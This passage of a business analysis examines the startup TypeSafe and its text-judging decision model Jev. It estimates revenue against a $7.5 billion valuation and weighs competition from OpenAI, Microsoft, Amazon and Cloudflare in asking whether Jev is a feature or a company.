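Revenue of $30 million to $140 million a year would be remarkable for a product less than a month old, but small next to the $7.5 billion valuation. For the valuation to equal ten years of revenue, TypeSafe would need to process about 49 trillion tokens a day, 5 to 25 times as many as in October, if it kept its price and sold nothing else.

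The estimates are probably higher than what TypeSafe actually receives. Resellers may keep a share, large customers may get discounts, and some tokens may come from free trials. October's volume may also include a lot of experimenting that later stopped. But a company that was testing Jev in October might have put it into a busy product by December, which would raise the volume.

TypeSafe also reported that Jev passed a million users within days. Two trillion tokens a day spread over a million users averages 2 million tokens each, which costs 8.4 cents a day or about $31 a year. Since many people who try a new model never return, a much smaller group of heavy users probably accounts for most of the volume. That would be good for TypeSafe if those users are companies with live products, but TypeSafe would also depend on a few customers who have the most to gain from finding a cheaper supplier.

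Almeida said that Jev was profitable after operating costs, though TypeSafe did not disclose its revenue. This eases the earlier doubt about whether TypeSafe subsidises Jev's price, but it is unclear which costs he counted. At 2 trillion tokens a day, TypeSafe would take in about $84,000 a day. Twenty employees at $500,000 a year each would cost about $27,000 a day, leaving $57,000 for servers and everything else. The whole company could therefore be profitable, but the profit could disappear once TypeSafe starts spending the new money on training.

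### Feature or company?

Sceptics can argue that a decision model is a feature that a large platform adds to its existing services, and that it is too small a product to support a company worth billions. A platform that owns a language model already has most of the technology, as well as the customers, contracts and servers.

Andreessen Horowitz's *avoiding death on the yellow brick road* offers a way to think about this danger. Its "Yellow Brick Road" is the path along which the large AI labs are moving and spending heavily, and startups on that path are in trouble. The labs are best suited to problems such as writing code or creating images, where a more capable model directly gives a better result. The essay is about companies that build applications and doesn't discuss TypeSafe.

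That applies at least partly to judgments about text. On Artificial Analysis's decision index, two general-purpose language models that reason before answering scored higher than every decision model, so better general models should also be better at judging text. But those two models took far longer to answer, so TypeSafe's position is safer where a program needs the result in a fraction of a second. TypeSafe is also more exposed than an application company would be, because it sells a model, which is the labs' own main product.

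The speed of TypeSafe's rivals is the best evidence for the sceptics. OpenAI, Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft all released competing services within 24 days of Jev's launch, Microsoft on the day TypeSafe announced its funding. In the August podcast, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who now works with Andreessen Horowitz, argued that giants like Microsoft worry about Amazon and Google and ignore startups, but Jev is a clear exception.

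TypeSafe's two years of specialised work on Jev are the best evidence on the other side. That work gave the company a good product and a head start, but so far not a lead that others can't close. Outside tests are split between Jev and OpenAI's service, and open models have caught up on accuracy.

Jev's low price doesn't protect TypeSafe much either. Its list price is less than half of OpenAI's, but Microsoft charges the same as TypeSafe, and Cloudflare's Clef-flash costs slightly less. If Jev's price halved, TypeSafe would need to sell 13 trillion tokens a day to earn $100 million a year, so a price war would hurt it far more than it would hurt a platform that earns its money elsewhere.

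Customers can also switch easily from Jev to OpenAI's service and back, although a careful company has to reset its thresholds first. TypeSafe therefore has to keep earning its customers with a better or cheaper model. Microsoft's use of Jev's request format shows how influential TypeSafe's design has been, but TypeSafe earns nothing when developers send Microsoft requests in that format.

On the same podcast, Casado answers this kind of argument by saying that startups can now raise enough money to compete with the giants on equal terms, and can turn spending on computing directly into growth. The round removes one of TypeSafe's disadvantages, because the company can now afford its own large supply of chips. But Microsoft and OpenAI already sell other products to many companies, an advantage the round doesn't give TypeSafe.

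So Jev as TypeSafe sold it in October looks more like a feature than a $7.5 billion company. The investors' case depends on what TypeSafe builds next. An obvious product would be a version of Jev that customers can train on their own labelled examples, as some of Cloudflare's partners can with Clef. A bank that trained Jev on years of its own messages would probably get more accurate answers. It would also have a much better reason to stay, because it would lose that training if it moved to OpenAI.

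The investors could also do well even if the sceptics are right. Cursor's backers made their money when a larger company bought it, and a platform might buy TypeSafe for its staff and its name. But the buyer would have to pay more than $7.5 billion for the investors to profit, and Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and OpenAI have already found they can offer a decision model without buying TypeSafe.
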